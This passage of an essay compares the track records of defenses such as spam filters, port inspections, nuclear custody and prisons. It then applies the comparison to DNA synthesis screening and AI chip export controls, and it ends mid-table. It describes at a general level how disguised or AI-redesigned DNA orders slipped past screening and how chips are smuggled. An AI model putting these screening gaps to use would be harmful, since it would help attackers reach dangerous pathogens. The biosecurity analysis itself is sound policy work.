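Spam filters can check every email at very little cost, but some spam still arrives. A spammer can open an account with the same email provider as his targets, test different wordings on it, and then send millions of people the one that gets past the filter. A filter that stopped 99.9% of a billion spam messages would still let a million through. Providers cannot measure their success rates exactly, because they learn about many misses only if users report them.

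Illegal cocaine production reached 3,708 tons in 2023 and seizures reached 2,275 tons, both records, according to UN figures reported in Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper. The authorities did not necessarily stop 61% of the supply, because the production figure is for pure cocaine, while seizures are weighed as found, often diluted, and may include cocaine from earlier years. Enough got through for the number of users to grow from 17 million to 25 million in ten years.

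Drug traffickers also adapt quickly. Cocaine seizures in Western and Central Europe rose sevenfold from 2014 to 2023, and in 2024 traffickers began to move away from large shipments, according to UNRIC's *Europe, the world’s second-largest market for cocaine* (2026). UN News' *Global drug use reaches record high as increasingly potent synthetic drugs spread* (2026) reports that heroin production fell sharply after Afghanistan banned opium growing in 2022. Growers elsewhere have not made up the shortfall, but traffickers appear to be switching to synthetic opioids, some more potent than fentanyl. If so, closing one source of supply has pushed traffickers into a trade that could do more harm than the original one.

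About 90% of the world's cargo travels in sea containers, and customs officers physically inspect only a small fraction of them, according to the EU Global Threats programme's *EU, WCO and UNODC Launch Joint Action to Strengthen Container Control* (2026). Scanners let officers see inside containers and vehicles without opening them, but they also cover only part of the traffic. At American border crossings, officers scanned 27% of commercial vehicles in 2024, up from 16% in 2020, and 8% of passenger vehicles, up from 2%, according to Medill on the Hill's *Lawmakers push to expand border scanning technology* (2026).

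Card payments leak much less. Fraud on cards from the European Economic Area (the EU plus three neighbors) came to €1.3 billion in 2024, or 0.033% of the value of all payments with those cards, according to the EBA and ECB's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025). By number, about 150 payments per million were fraudulent. That is about a third of the rate of fake banknotes in Canada in 2004, which was 470 per million genuine notes. Whether card payments count as leaky depends on the threshold one chooses.

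### Testing the features

The table compares all eight defenses on features that might explain a very good record. Encryption here means AES, since the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 probably affect elliptic curves. The entries are judgments, and someone who didn't know how well each defense had worked might have made different ones.

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Cockpits | Banknotes | AES | Spam filters | Drug interdiction | Containers | Cards |
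|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few targets | yes | partly | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| A chokepoint the defender controls | yes | yes | partly | yes | yes | partly | yes | yes |
| Cheap and accurate verification | yes | yes | yes | yes | partly | no | no | partly |
| Attackers must appear in person and risk capture | yes | yes | partly | no | no | partly | partly | partly |
| One accountable owner with a large budget per target | yes | partly | partly | no | no | no | no | partly |
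| Slow change in attack methods | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Few legitimate users to inconvenience | yes | yes | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| Failures are seen and repaired | partly | partly | yes | partly | partly | no | no | yes |

A feature is not necessary if some defense succeeds without it. Banknotes number in the billions, almost everyone uses them, and a central bank can spend very little on protecting each one. So a defense can be nearly perfect without having few targets, few legitimate users or a large budget per target. AES is also nearly perfect, though it has no physical barrier and attackers can try to break it without appearing in person or risking capture.

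A feature is not sufficient for near-perfect reliability if some defense has it and still lets threats through. A chokepoint is not sufficient. Every sea container goes through a port, every email through a mail server, and every card payment through a system that can refuse it, but some contraband, spam and fraud still get through. Seeing failures and responding to them is not sufficient either. Cardholders notice many fraudulent payments on their statements, and banks have strong reasons to act, but fraud continues.

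None of the four leaky defenses protects only a few targets, so we cannot tell from them whether having few targets is enough for near-perfect reliability. Stocks of weapons-usable uranium and plutonium are a better test because they exist in only 22 countries. These stocks are usually guarded, but thieves have still stolen from them.

Only two features, slow change in attack methods and cheap, accurate verification, are fully present in all four successes and in none of the leaky defenses. Slow change is a doubtful explanation because it may result from success. Hijackers imitated successful hijackings, for example, so a defense that lets few attacks succeed also gives attackers less to copy. Slow change is also hard to judge in advance. In the summer of 2001, hijacking would have looked like a crime whose methods had barely changed in thirty years.

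The link between easy verification and reliability has a more convincing explanation. A cashier can check a banknote in a second, and a pilot can see on a screen who is at the cockpit door, but checking a container is slow. More than 88,500 truck, rail and sea containers entered the United States each day in fiscal year 2024, according to GAO, Congress's auditing agency. If two officers needed four hours to unpack and search each one, searching them all would take 88,500 officers a day. Customs therefore has to choose which containers to check. Even a perfect scanner that examined 27% of trucks at random would miss 73% of the smugglers, and more would get through if they could predict which trucks would be scanned.

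### Which combinations do the work

A chokepoint and good verification seem to depend on each other. Without a quick test for drugs, inspectors at a port can't easily tell smugglers from honest traders. Good verification is also of limited use without a chokepoint, because attackers can go where nobody checks. Canadian forgers did this by copying old notes that shops still accepted.

European card payments provide some evidence that better verification at an existing chokepoint reduces fraud. EU rules require strong customer authentication for many payments, which means two different kinds of proof, such as a password and a code sent to the customer's phone. The EBA and ECB found that card fraud rates were about 17 times higher when the other party was outside the EEA, where the requirement may not apply, than for domestic payments. Part of the gap probably has other causes, since criminals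 may prefer to use stolen cards abroad. But among bank transfers, those with strong authentication had higher fraud rates than those without it, probably because banks apply it to riskier payments.

Bank transfers also show the limits of verification. Criminals obtained more than half the value of fraudulent transfers by manipulating the payer, for instance by posing as his bank. Verifying the payer's identity doesn't stop this fraud, because the real customer makes the transfer. Ports have a similar weakness. The World Customs Organization analyzed over 2,600 drug seizures from containers in 2023 and 2024 and found that about 68% of the smuggling methods involved help from an insider, according to the World Shipping Council's *From campaign to trusted partnership* (2025). The share could be higher among shipments that officers missed, because insiders can help shipments avoid seizure.

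So the combination needs a third part, a limit on what one authorized person can do alone. Nuclear custodians follow the two-person rule. Airlines have a weaker version. Two pilots normally share the cockpit, but either can crash the aircraft, which is how the defense has failed since 2001. AES cannot stop a key's owner from giving the key away, but this exposes only the messages that key protects.

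These three parts can explain why governments that guard both warheads and nuclear material have had only material stolen. A worker acting alone can take uranium a little at a time, and the plant's measurements may not show the loss. When one owner protects two things with different results, comparing them gives better evidence than the table does, because more of the other conditions are the same.

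### Blocking attacks, discouraging them and surviving them

A defense can have a good record because it stops nearly every attempt, because very few attempts are made, or because successful attempts do little damage. AES is the only one of the eight cases with strong evidence that it stops nearly every attempt, because experts have attacked it openly for decades without finding a practical break of the full cipher.

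Nuclear weapons and cockpits have good security records mainly because few people attack them. Attackers have to come in person, will probably die or go to prison, need skilled partners who may inform on them, and have easier ways to kill people.

A defense that depends on attempts being rare can fail when they become more common, even if it still stops the same share of them. Suppose it stops 90% of attempts and faces one every 20 years. An attack then succeeds once every 200 years on average. If attacks become cheap and anonymous, and attempts rise to five a year as a result, one succeeds every two years on average.

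Banknote and card systems can tolerate many successful frauds because each one does limited damage. Fraud accounts for 0.033% of the value of card payments, and the same share of the world's nuclear warheads would be four weapons. Institutions can also spread the financial losses from fraud, whereas no compensation could reverse the destruction of a city. In 2024, European cardholders bore 38% of the losses from card fraud, and banks and other payment firms bore most of the rest.

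Lohn's lists of advantages in cyber conflict are a partial check on the table, because he took them from writing about hacking and not from these cases. Several of them match features in the table, but the table leaves out quick recovery from a successful attack. Quick recovery would help explain why people tolerate card fraud, but it would not reduce the number of attacks that succeed.

### Prison escapes

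High-security prisons were not among the cases that suggested these features, so they provide a fairer test. They have nearly all of the features and should therefore have a very good record of preventing escapes. There are few such prisons, every prisoner has to get past the same walls and gates, and officers can check that prisoners are present by counting heads. A prisoner must attempt the escape in person, and the staff usually find out quickly if he succeeds.

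The prediction holds in England and Wales. HMPPS (2026), the prison and probation service, reports that no Category A prisoners, those whose escape would be most dangerous to the public, escaped in the year to March 2026, and that only two have done so in 29 years. No prisoner of any category escaped from inside a closed prison that year. In the United States, nobody has escaped from ADX Florence, the federal "supermax" prison in Colorado, since it opened in 1994, according to Corrections1, a news site for prison staff. Federal officials told the fact-checker Catharine Richert in 2009 that nobody had escaped up to then.

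Prisoners have years to study a prison and a strong motive to leave it, so this record is more impressive than one that nobody has tested. Still, the number of serious attempts is unknown, and the features do not guarantee that no one escapes. The drug trafficker Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán escaped from prison in Mexico in 2001 and again in 2015, the second time through a tunnel that avoided every gate.

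Escapes are more common where the chokepoint is weaker. All 14 escapes in England and Wales that year were from escorts, the staff who take prisoners to places such as courts and hospitals. Contractors ran 589,420 of these journeys and 11 prisoners escaped, about one per 54,000 journeys. The success rate per attempt is higher, because most prisoners on a journey do not try to escape.

Prisons and escorts released 192 people by mistake, nearly 14 times the number who escaped. Typical causes are a misplaced warrant or a wrongly calculated sentence. By definition, nobody tricked the staff into these releases, so they are not attacks. But they show that it is much easier to verify that a prisoner is in his cell than that the law requires him to stay there. The Air Force made a similar mistake at Minot, where the missiles were in plain view and nobody checked whether they were armed.

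The same prisons are bad at keeping things out. Staff across England and Wales recorded 26,630 finds of drugs and 11,916 finds of mobile phones during the year. The *HM Chief Inspector of Prisons for England and Wales Annual Report 2025–26* describes criminals using drones to deliver ever larger packages. Escapes and smuggling involve the same owner, the same walls and many of the same staff. But a drone pilot can stay outside, a phone is much easier to hide than a person, and a head count doesn't reveal a smuggled phone. These are the differences we would expect from the table.

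The inspectors also found "worrying failings in security" in the long-term high-security prisons, including poorly trained staff, broken cameras and windows that were easy to breach. Still, no Category A prisoner escaped, so an excellent record coexisted with poor maintenance, as it has with nuclear weapons. Perhaps the remaining layers were strong enough, or nobody capable tried to exploit the gaps.

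### Smallpox stocks

The World Health Organization (WHO) declared smallpox eradicated in 1980 and recommended keeping the virus at only two sites. Those sites are now a laboratory of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and the VECTOR center in Novosibirsk, Russia. The virus should be easier to guard than almost anything else because it has only two sites, two accountable owners and very few legitimate users. No theft from either site is publicly known.

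WHO teams are supposed to inspect each site every two years. On their latest visit to Atlanta, they found nothing that needed immediate correction (WHO, 2026). Inspections have sometimes been late. WHO's *Biosafety inspection reports* lists no inspection of VECTOR between February 2019 and October 2023, a period that includes the COVID-19 pandemic.

On July 1, 2014, a scientist was clearing out a cold room that several laboratories shared near Washington, DC. His own laboratory, part of the US drug regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), was about to move. He found 12 cardboard boxes containing 327 sealed vials, six of them labeled as smallpox virus. Relias Media's *Live smallpox long forgotten at the NIH* reports that some of the virus was still live. In the 34 years since eradication, governments had been guarding two sites that held the virus, but this third site was not on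 their list.

FDA (2016) reviewed how this happened. The vials were labeled with dates from 1946 to 1964, but nobody could determine who had made them or how they had reached the cold room. No single person was responsible for the room. The agency had not fully inventoried its laboratories in 1980, when laboratories consolidated their smallpox stocks, or in 2003, when new American rules on dangerous pathogens took effect. The response was also poor. Five hours passed before anyone called the official responsible for such material, and a manager then carried the boxes to another building by hand.

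The agency now requires a named person responsible for every storage unit, an up-to-date electronic inventory, and the transfer or destruction of dangerous samples when a scientist leaves. It also planned unannounced audits. These changes add an accountable owner and a way to detect failures, two features from the table that the cold room lacked.

Smallpox therefore supports the list only in part. The declared sites fit it, but counting them as "few targets" assumed that the defender knew where all the targets were. A complete inventory therefore belongs on the list too. It is much easier to keep for things that nobody can copy, such as warheads with factory serial numbers, than for a virus, which someone can grow and divide among vials that nobody else knows about. The National Academies add that scientists could now recreate live smallpox virus from its published genome, so guarding every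 existing vial would no longer block every way of obtaining it.

### The limits of eight cases

Eight features, each present or absent, can combine in 256 ways, and eight defenses can cover at most eight of those combinations. Nuclear weapons fully have seven of the features, so their record is not enough to determine which of the seven matter. Some features also tend to occur together. For example, an owner with few targets can afford to spend more on each, so the effects of small numbers and large budgets are hard to separate.

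The cases are not fully independent either. Much of the world's cocaine travels in containers, so drug interdiction and container inspection are partly the same defense. The records also use different measures, and nobody knows what share of drug shipments gets through. GAO found that US customs had not clearly defined its measure of inspection rates or reported results for it, so the agency is unlikely to know how much it misses.

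A better study would choose its cases by a rule that ignores how well the defenses worked. Researchers could take a hundred currencies, have people who don't know the counterfeiting rates score each currency's security features, and compare the scores with the rates. The same method would work for prisons, because many countries count escapes. Until someone does this, the idea that near-perfect reliability goes with a combination of a chokepoint, easy verification and limits on insiders is a reasonable hypothesis with a plausible mechanism, and it has passed one test and part of another.

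### Whether organizations can sustain such records

Several features depend on people doing careful work for decades while nothing seems to happen. Sociologists have long disagreed about whether organizations can do that. Charles Perrow argued in the 1980s that serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody can fully foresee, and in which trouble spreads too fast for operators to stop it. His view became known as normal accident theory.

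High-reliability theorists are more optimistic. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and electricity grids, and concluded that some organizations run dangerous operations with very few accidents. *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists the practices they credit for this, including backup channels, constant training, a strong safety culture, learning from near misses, and letting the people closest to a problem act on it.

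The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety*, using the history of American nuclear weapons. The weapons seemed to have an excellent safety record, but he found a series of close calls in formerly secret archives. His criticism applies to any defense whose main evidence is the absence of disasters, because the organization can keep its near misses secret. The Air Force's list of incidents left out the Minot flight, which suggests that even insiders may not see every near miss.

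Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, criticize both theories. They quote a definition by Karlene Roberts, one of the high-reliability researchers, under which an organization qualifies if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not. They object that one can imagine a failure at every second of the day, so even an organization with one accident a day might pass, with 86,399 apparent successes daily. Counting warhead-years or checked bags as attacks is the same mistake. Dulac and colleagues would compare accident rates for particular activities, and by that standard landing on an aircraft carrier is relatively dangerous.

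They also argue that the organizations in these studies had unusually easy conditions. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft far apart, so they have time to correct mistakes. Aircraft carriers in peacetime can cancel flights in bad weather. Safety was the main goal of most of these organizations, and their technology changed slowly. Most organizations have to trade safety against something else, as nuclear forces do when they spread weapons out to survive an attack.

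Dulac and colleagues argue that Perrow treats backups as the only way to make a system safer, when designers can also remove a hazard or simplify the system, which they consider cheaper and more effective. Perrow is right that backups can cause accidents. In 1966 a piece of metal that engineers had added to a Michigan reactor for safety broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. On the Germanwings flight, the reinforced cockpit door kept the captain out while the co-pilot crashed the plane.

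All of this research concerns accidents, and attackers make the problem harder. A carrier crew lands aircraft constantly and learns from every bad landing, whereas a guard at a weapons store may never meet a thief and can learn only from exercises. Witnesses said that managers at Y-12 had rigged those exercises for years. High-reliability practices probably help, but there is little evidence that they can keep people alert for decades when attacks are so rare.

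Defenses that need less vigilance should last longer. AES is just as hard to break when its users are inattentive, and a cockpit door that locks by default protects a tired crew as well as an alert one. Removing the uranium from a research reactor has the same advantage, because a lapse by the guards can no longer let someone steal enough material for a bomb.

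## AI-enabled threats that need a physical step: pathogens and large computing clusters

Two threats that people associate with AI still depend on physical objects. Someone who wants to release an engineered pathogen has to make it in a laboratory, however much an AI model helps with the planning. Training a leading AI model takes tens of thousands of specialized chips and enough electricity for a large town. Defenders can guard these objects, so these are the AI-related threats most likely to have the features that nuclear custody and cockpit doors share.

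### Where a biological plan becomes material

A pathogen's genome is the DNA or RNA containing the instructions for building it. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, a 2026 roadmap from the think tank IFP, points out that until recently, anyone who wanted a pathogen's genome needed the pathogen itself. That changed in 2002, when scientists in New York made a working poliovirus from synthetic pieces. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) says that one of the scientists meant the work as a warning that terrorists could do the same.

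Researchers now routinely order DNA online from companies that make the sequence they specify and ship it to them. Murphy, Wheeler and Horvitz, in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, call synthesis a key chokepoint because it turns a digital design into physical instructions. An AI model can suggest a sequence to anyone, but the sequence has no physical effect until someone makes the DNA.

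An attacker who obtains the DNA for a virus must still produce infectious virus from it in a laboratory, which is usually harder than getting the DNA, and then grow and release the virus. Screening DNA orders is therefore only one of several obstacles. But the Federation of American Scientists' *Securing Cell-Free Biomanufacturing as a Strategic National Capability* (2026) describes controls on synthesis and exports as the main regulatory safeguards against making harmful agents from scratch, and warns that they are not keeping pace with falling technical barriers.

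### How screening works

Suppliers that screen orders check both the sequence and the customer. Software compares the ordered sequence with the genomes of regulated pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, a human expert decides whether to accept the order, investigate the customer further or refuse. Suppliers also verify the customer's identity, check government watch lists and, for dangerous sequences, check whether the buyer works at a genuine laboratory and has a reason to want them. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), which five companies founded in 2009, have agreed to do both checks and to keep records for eight years.

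Checking DNA orders for dangerous sequences is harder than checking a banknote for its hologram. Scientists disagree about which sequences are dangerous, and dangerous organisms share some genes with harmless ones. Experts have to investigate false alarms, and their time has not become cheaper as DNA has. In 2009 two of the largest manufacturers proposed a faster, fully automatic check against a list of worrying sequences that they would keep up to date. Critics said it would catch less than many companies' existing methods, and the two withdrew the plan within months.

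Software has improved since then. Edison, Toner and Esvelt (2026) say in *Assembling unregulated DNA segments bypasses synthesis screening* that free programs now detect regulated sequences reliably, with very few false alarms and almost no delay. Esvelt has an interest in this claim, because he founded the organization behind one of the programs. Judging the buyer remains difficult, because a vaccine developer and an attacker may order the same sequence. Esvelt (2024) testified to the US Senate that nobody tells suppliers which researchers and projects are legitimate. Airlines similarly find it easier to check a pilot's license than the pilot's intentions.

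### How many suppliers screen

The usual estimate is that 80% of the world's synthetic DNA comes from suppliers that screen. EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) traces the figure to the IGSC, which suggested that its members had about 80% of global capacity. Nobody knows what share of the DNA sold is screened. The figure also doesn't measure how many companies screen, which matters more to an attacker, who can pick a small supplier as easily as a large one.

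In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) aim for more than 80% of companies to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and for 90% to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If exactly 80% of companies screened, and 90% of those identified dangerous sequences, a supplier chosen at random would catch a dangerous order 72% of the time. That is about as effective as the cockpit door in Stewart and Mueller's model, and far from near-perfect.

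The targets include keeping attackers unsure which suppliers might fill an order, because an attacker who knew which ones did not screen would do much better than chance. At 72%, an attacker who had to guess would meet two or three refusals, on average, before succeeding. He could keep trying if suppliers only refused him, but if they reported every refusal, police would have several chances to find him before he succeeded. Reporting may therefore add more protection than a modest improvement in the software. Sentinel Bio, the nonprofit where Monrad and his colleagues work, is now looking for better ways to pass warnings to the police.

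### The test with disguised orders

With law enforcement's knowledge, Edison and colleagues tested suppliers by ordering DNA from the 1918 influenza virus, which killed about 50 million people, and from the gene for ricin, a poison. They disguised the orders, but a supplier following US government guidance should still have recognized them. Thirty-six of 38 suppliers shipped influenza DNA. Only one of the 36 asked for proof that a third party had authorized the work, and it asked about the ricin, not the influenza. The results reflect suppliers' practices in October 2023, according to an article republished by UNMC, a medical center in Nebraska.

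The failure rate of 95%, with a 95% range of about 82% to 99%, is almost the same as in the 2015 tests of American airport checkpoints. But airport screeners had orders to stop what the testers carried, while these suppliers broke no law, because American rules cover DNA that can produce the whole virus but not the pieces. Several IGSC members told the researchers that they had recognized the sequences and shipped them anyway, because each shipment was legal and harmless by itself. The researchers could not tell from the test how many of the others had noticed. The failure rate is therefore a better measure of the whole voluntary system than of the software.

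The IGSC called the study misleading. According to Epstein and colleagues, the group said the companies knew the orders were connected with prominent laboratories at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and had screened them correctly. Edison and colleagues say they ordered under a pseudonym with no relevant publications and gave the address of an office without a laboratory. The two accounts are hard to reconcile. A link to a famous university would be a fair reason to trust a customer, but a supplier would still need to confirm the link was real.

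The results of a second round of orders are harder to explain away. Several weeks after the police were due to have spoken to the suppliers, the researchers sent undisguised orders for influenza DNA to eight American companies outside the IGSC. All eight filled them, and none verified the buyer's identity or reported the order. IFP's roadmap reports that a supplier likewise sent part of the Ebola virus genome to the authors' shared office without asking any questions.

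Edison and colleagues did not show that the buyers could have made a virus. They used harmless equivalents to confirm that the pieces would fit together, but did not attempt the harder steps. They think the 1918 virus would probably not cause a pandemic today, because related strains have left people with some immunity. However, they add that even a 10% chance of a pandemic would mean several million deaths on average. Esvelt told the Senate that fissile materials are not regulated the way these pieces are.

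The suppliers didn't do more mainly because a company that holds up an order to ask questions can lose the customer to one that doesn't. France offers some evidence that law can change this. After word spread in 2024 that French rules covered certain pieces of dangerous genomes, more suppliers with French customers adopted screening tools, including some that had earlier turned down free ones. Edison and colleagues call this a natural experiment, but they give no figures.

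### Proteins redesigned by AI

Screening software looks for resemblance to known threats, so a protein that works like a toxin but has an unfamiliar sequence might escape it. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), published in *Science*, tested this with AI programs that redesign proteins. The team, which included Microsoft researchers, DNA suppliers and makers of screening software, produced thousands of variants that existing tools missed, then helped the software makers write a patch. In a second trial, the patched tools caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences, according to the trade publication GlobalSpec.

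If each redesigned sequence had an independent 3% chance of passing the screen, an attacker who submitted 100 would have a 95% chance of getting at least one through. He would also set off about 97 alarms, which should be enough to end the attempt if someone investigates them. The variants exist only as computer predictions, so nobody knows how many would work as real proteins. An attacker would need one that both passed the screen and worked, and he would have to make it to find out whether it worked.

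Redesigning a whole virus seems to be harder than redesigning one protein. Edison and colleagues mention an AI model that designed working bacteria-infecting viruses, all at least 93% similar to natural ones. The researchers expect screening to recognize anything that close to a known virus. This is somewhat reassuring because viruses, unlike toxins, can spread by themselves.

In September 2026, NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* described another approach, a prototype from Google DeepMind that puts a hidden watermark in AI-designed proteins so that suppliers can tell where a design came from. A watermark could help suppliers approve legitimate orders faster, but it would not stop an attacker who used a program that doesn't add one.

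The episode resembles the replacement of a banknote series. Friendly researchers found the weakness, and the defenders repaired it before any known attack. It is less certain that they can keep doing so. Monrad and colleagues write that technical advances in the six months to November 2026 have made the usual form of screening insufficient on its own, and that many current procedures may become inadequate without further patches as AI agents grow more skilled. They say they are prepared to give screening a lower priority if it stops being robust.

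### What the law requires

The US government issued voluntary screening guidance in 2010 and expanded it in 2023. A 2024 framework would have required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that said they screened. The Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025 and promised a replacement within about 90 days, but the replacement came fifteen months late, on November 5, 2026.

The new policy is considerably stronger, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*. When it takes full effect in October 2027, anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. NIST, the standards agency that runs the encryption competitions, will test the screening software and stage mock attacks on suppliers. Software operators must report suspicious orders directly to federal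 authorities. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

The policy does not cover private buyers. A supplier that also serves customers the policy covers may decide to screen everyone, but one that serves only private buyers has little reason to pay for screening. A future president could also revise the policy, as happened to the last one, and NIST's work depends on funding that Congress has yet to guarantee. Two bills before Congress would go further. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* describes one of them, a bipartisan Senate bill that would require every supplier selling to American customers to screen its orders, and would back this with audits and adversarial tests.

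Industry resistance does not seem to be the main obstacle to mandatory DNA synthesis screening. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) presents an open letter asking for a law requiring screening and recordkeeping, signed by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and by leaders of American DNA manufacturers. Companies that already screen would gain if the law made their competitors do the same.

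In guidance published in October 2024, Britain asked suppliers to verify every customer's identity and to have customers update their details every 18 months. The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that would make screening a legal duty, but it was still under consideration in mid-2026. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers will want to keep American customers. That incentive is weaker for suppliers who sell mainly in their own countries. Edison and colleagues cite an estimate that Chinese suppliers, none of which they tested, have 40% of the world market.

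### Machines and natural sources

A benchtop synthesizer makes DNA inside the customer's own laboratory, so no supplier sees the order. The new American policy requires such a machine to block any job that approved screening software has not authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use. As with photocopiers that block the copying of banknotes, older machines without the safeguard keep working. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, points out in 王's *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (2026), a Chinese news report, that the policy covers only new machines. It encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange old ones but does not require them to. Monrad and colleagues say that, as far as they can tell, no one works full-time on securing these machines.

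Gronvall also notes that people can alter DNA in many ways without synthesizing it from scratch. Many dangerous pathogens still exist in nature, in patients or in laboratory collections, and checks on DNA orders do not guard those sources. Synthesis matters most for viruses that no longer circulate, such as smallpox and the 1918 influenza, and for new ones that exist only as designs. DNA screening is therefore a chokepoint for only some biological attacks. Gronvall supports it as one measure among many and would put more money into vaccines and hospital preparedness, which help whatever the source of an outbreak.

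### How much AI helps novices

If only a few hundred experts could make a dangerous virus, imperfect screening might be good enough. The case for much better screening depends largely on whether AI is increasing that number. Written tests suggest that it could be. The Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues published in 2025, asks practical questions about troubleshooting laboratory work. Expert virologists correctly answered 22% of the questions matched to their specialties, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 44%. In a small trial that Anthropic ran before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, people who planned a biological attack on paper with the model's help scored about two and a half times as high as people who had only the internet.

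Evidence from laboratories is weaker. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which 153 novices attempted harmless tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus. All of them could use the internet, and some could also use AI models. About 5% of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the data were consistent with anything from a modest reduction to a 2.6-fold increase.

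Skeptics have long argued that biology depends on tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire by practice and cannot easily write down. A model that answers questions well may still be unable to tell a beginner what his hands are doing wrong. On this view, scores on written tests greatly overstate the danger. Skeptics can point to the trial, in which more than nine in ten novices failed even with help.

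More worried readers can point out that only about nine participants in the whole trial completed the core tasks, too few to rule out a large effect. The models dated from mid-2025, and newer ones are much more capable. Participants had weeks, while a determined attacker might have years. Novices may also be the wrong group to study, since good advice might help someone with a biology degree, who already has the basic skills, more than it helps a beginner.

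Both readings fit the data. A 1.4-fold improvement in one step would matter little, but a plan has many steps, and the same improvement applied independently to each of five would raise the chance of completing them all more than fivefold. The trial found no such rise in completed work, so either the gains did not multiply or the trial was too small to detect one. A larger trial with current models and trained biologists would be more informative than another written test.

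Epstein and colleagues describe a similar split over screening itself. Some experts think it is largely for show, because universities already supervise their researchers. Others value it mainly because it protects the industry from liability, and a third group thinks it is essential because AI could let a malicious person engineer a pandemic. Epstein and colleagues favor caution because more people will acquire the relevant skills as biotechnology grows, whether or not AI speeds this up.

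### Why AI chips resemble fissile material

The chips used to train the most powerful AI models come from an unusually narrow supply chain, which helps governments that want to control who trains those models. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the leading chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them. TSMC depends on machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes them. Enriched uranium is one of the few other industrial products with so few makers.

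Training is also hard to hide. A leading chip uses about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the servers, network and cooling. A cluster of 100,000 therefore uses 150 megawatts, as much as about 125,000 American homes. A site of that size needs its own substations and rows of cooling equipment, which satellites can photograph. A uranium enrichment plant can be easier to hide because it can be smaller and underground.

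A leak of chips is easier to tolerate than a leak of uranium. A few kilograms of stolen nuclear material could be enough for a bomb, but training a leading model takes far more than a few hundred stolen chips. Chips also lose their value within several years as better ones appear, while plutonium remains usable for thousands of years.

The comparison fails in other respects. Very few people have a legitimate use for highly enriched uranium, but universities, hospitals and ordinary companies use AI chips, and manufacturers sell millions a year. A government also cannot tell a dangerous training run from a harmless one by looking at the building. The companies that control the supply of chips want to sell them, whereas no government with nuclear weapons treats bomb material as an export business. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip, which export rules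 had barred, to approved customers in China.

### Smuggling and location checks

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and smugglers have evaded the rules ever since. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Grunewald and Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because little is known about the smuggling. Nuclear custodians can see when a warhead is missing, but once a chip has left the factory and passed through two or three resellers, nobody may be responsible for knowing where it is.

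If the central figure is right, more chips were smuggled than the 100,000 in the first version of Colossus, the cluster that Elon Musk's xAI built in Tennessee in 2024. The smuggled chips were scattered among many buyers, so they did not form a cluster of that size. Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries without smuggling them. Export controls have probably made large clusters in China scarcer and more expensive, but they are not close to stopping every chip.

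Location checks would let sellers notice that a chip had moved. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server measures how long the answer takes. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the round trip from a server in Singapore takes five milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 kilometers away and cannot be in China. Delaying the answer only makes the chip look farther away. To make it look closer, a smuggler would have to extract the key and put it in another device near the server, so the method depends on how well the key is protected.

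In May 2025, American senators introduced the Chip Security Act, a bill to require such checks on exported chips. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built optional software that could do something similar. An optional check will mostly confirm the location of chips whose owners have nothing to hide. Even a compulsory check would show only where a chip is, not who is renting it or what it is computing.

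### What chip controls cannot reach

Unlike the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb, the computing needed to reach a given level of AI ability has been falling quickly. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that better methods had halved it roughly every eight months. At that rate, a model that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 1,600 of the same chips in four years, and fewer if the chips improve. A site with 1,600 chips fits in an ordinary warehouse and looks like thousands of other data centers. This trend is why Toner expects attempts to lock abilities away to fail.

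Running a finished model takes much less hardware than training it. A model with 600 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 600 gigabytes. A single server with eight H200 chips has over 1,100 gigabytes of chip memory, so anyone who obtains a copy of the model can run it without a large cluster. Chip controls can therefore affect who trains the first model with a dangerous ability and how soon others follow, but they do little to limit who uses such a model once copies are available.

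### Scoring the two threats

The table scores both threats on the features from the earlier comparison and on two more drawn from the cases of prisons, pilots and smallpox vials. As before, the entries are judgments. The second column covers DNA orders and machines, and the third covers the training of leading models, not their use.

| Feature | Synthetic DNA | Training leading AI models |
|---|---|---|
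| Few targets | no | partly |
| A chokepoint the defender controls | partly | yes |
| Cheap and accurate verification | partly | partly |
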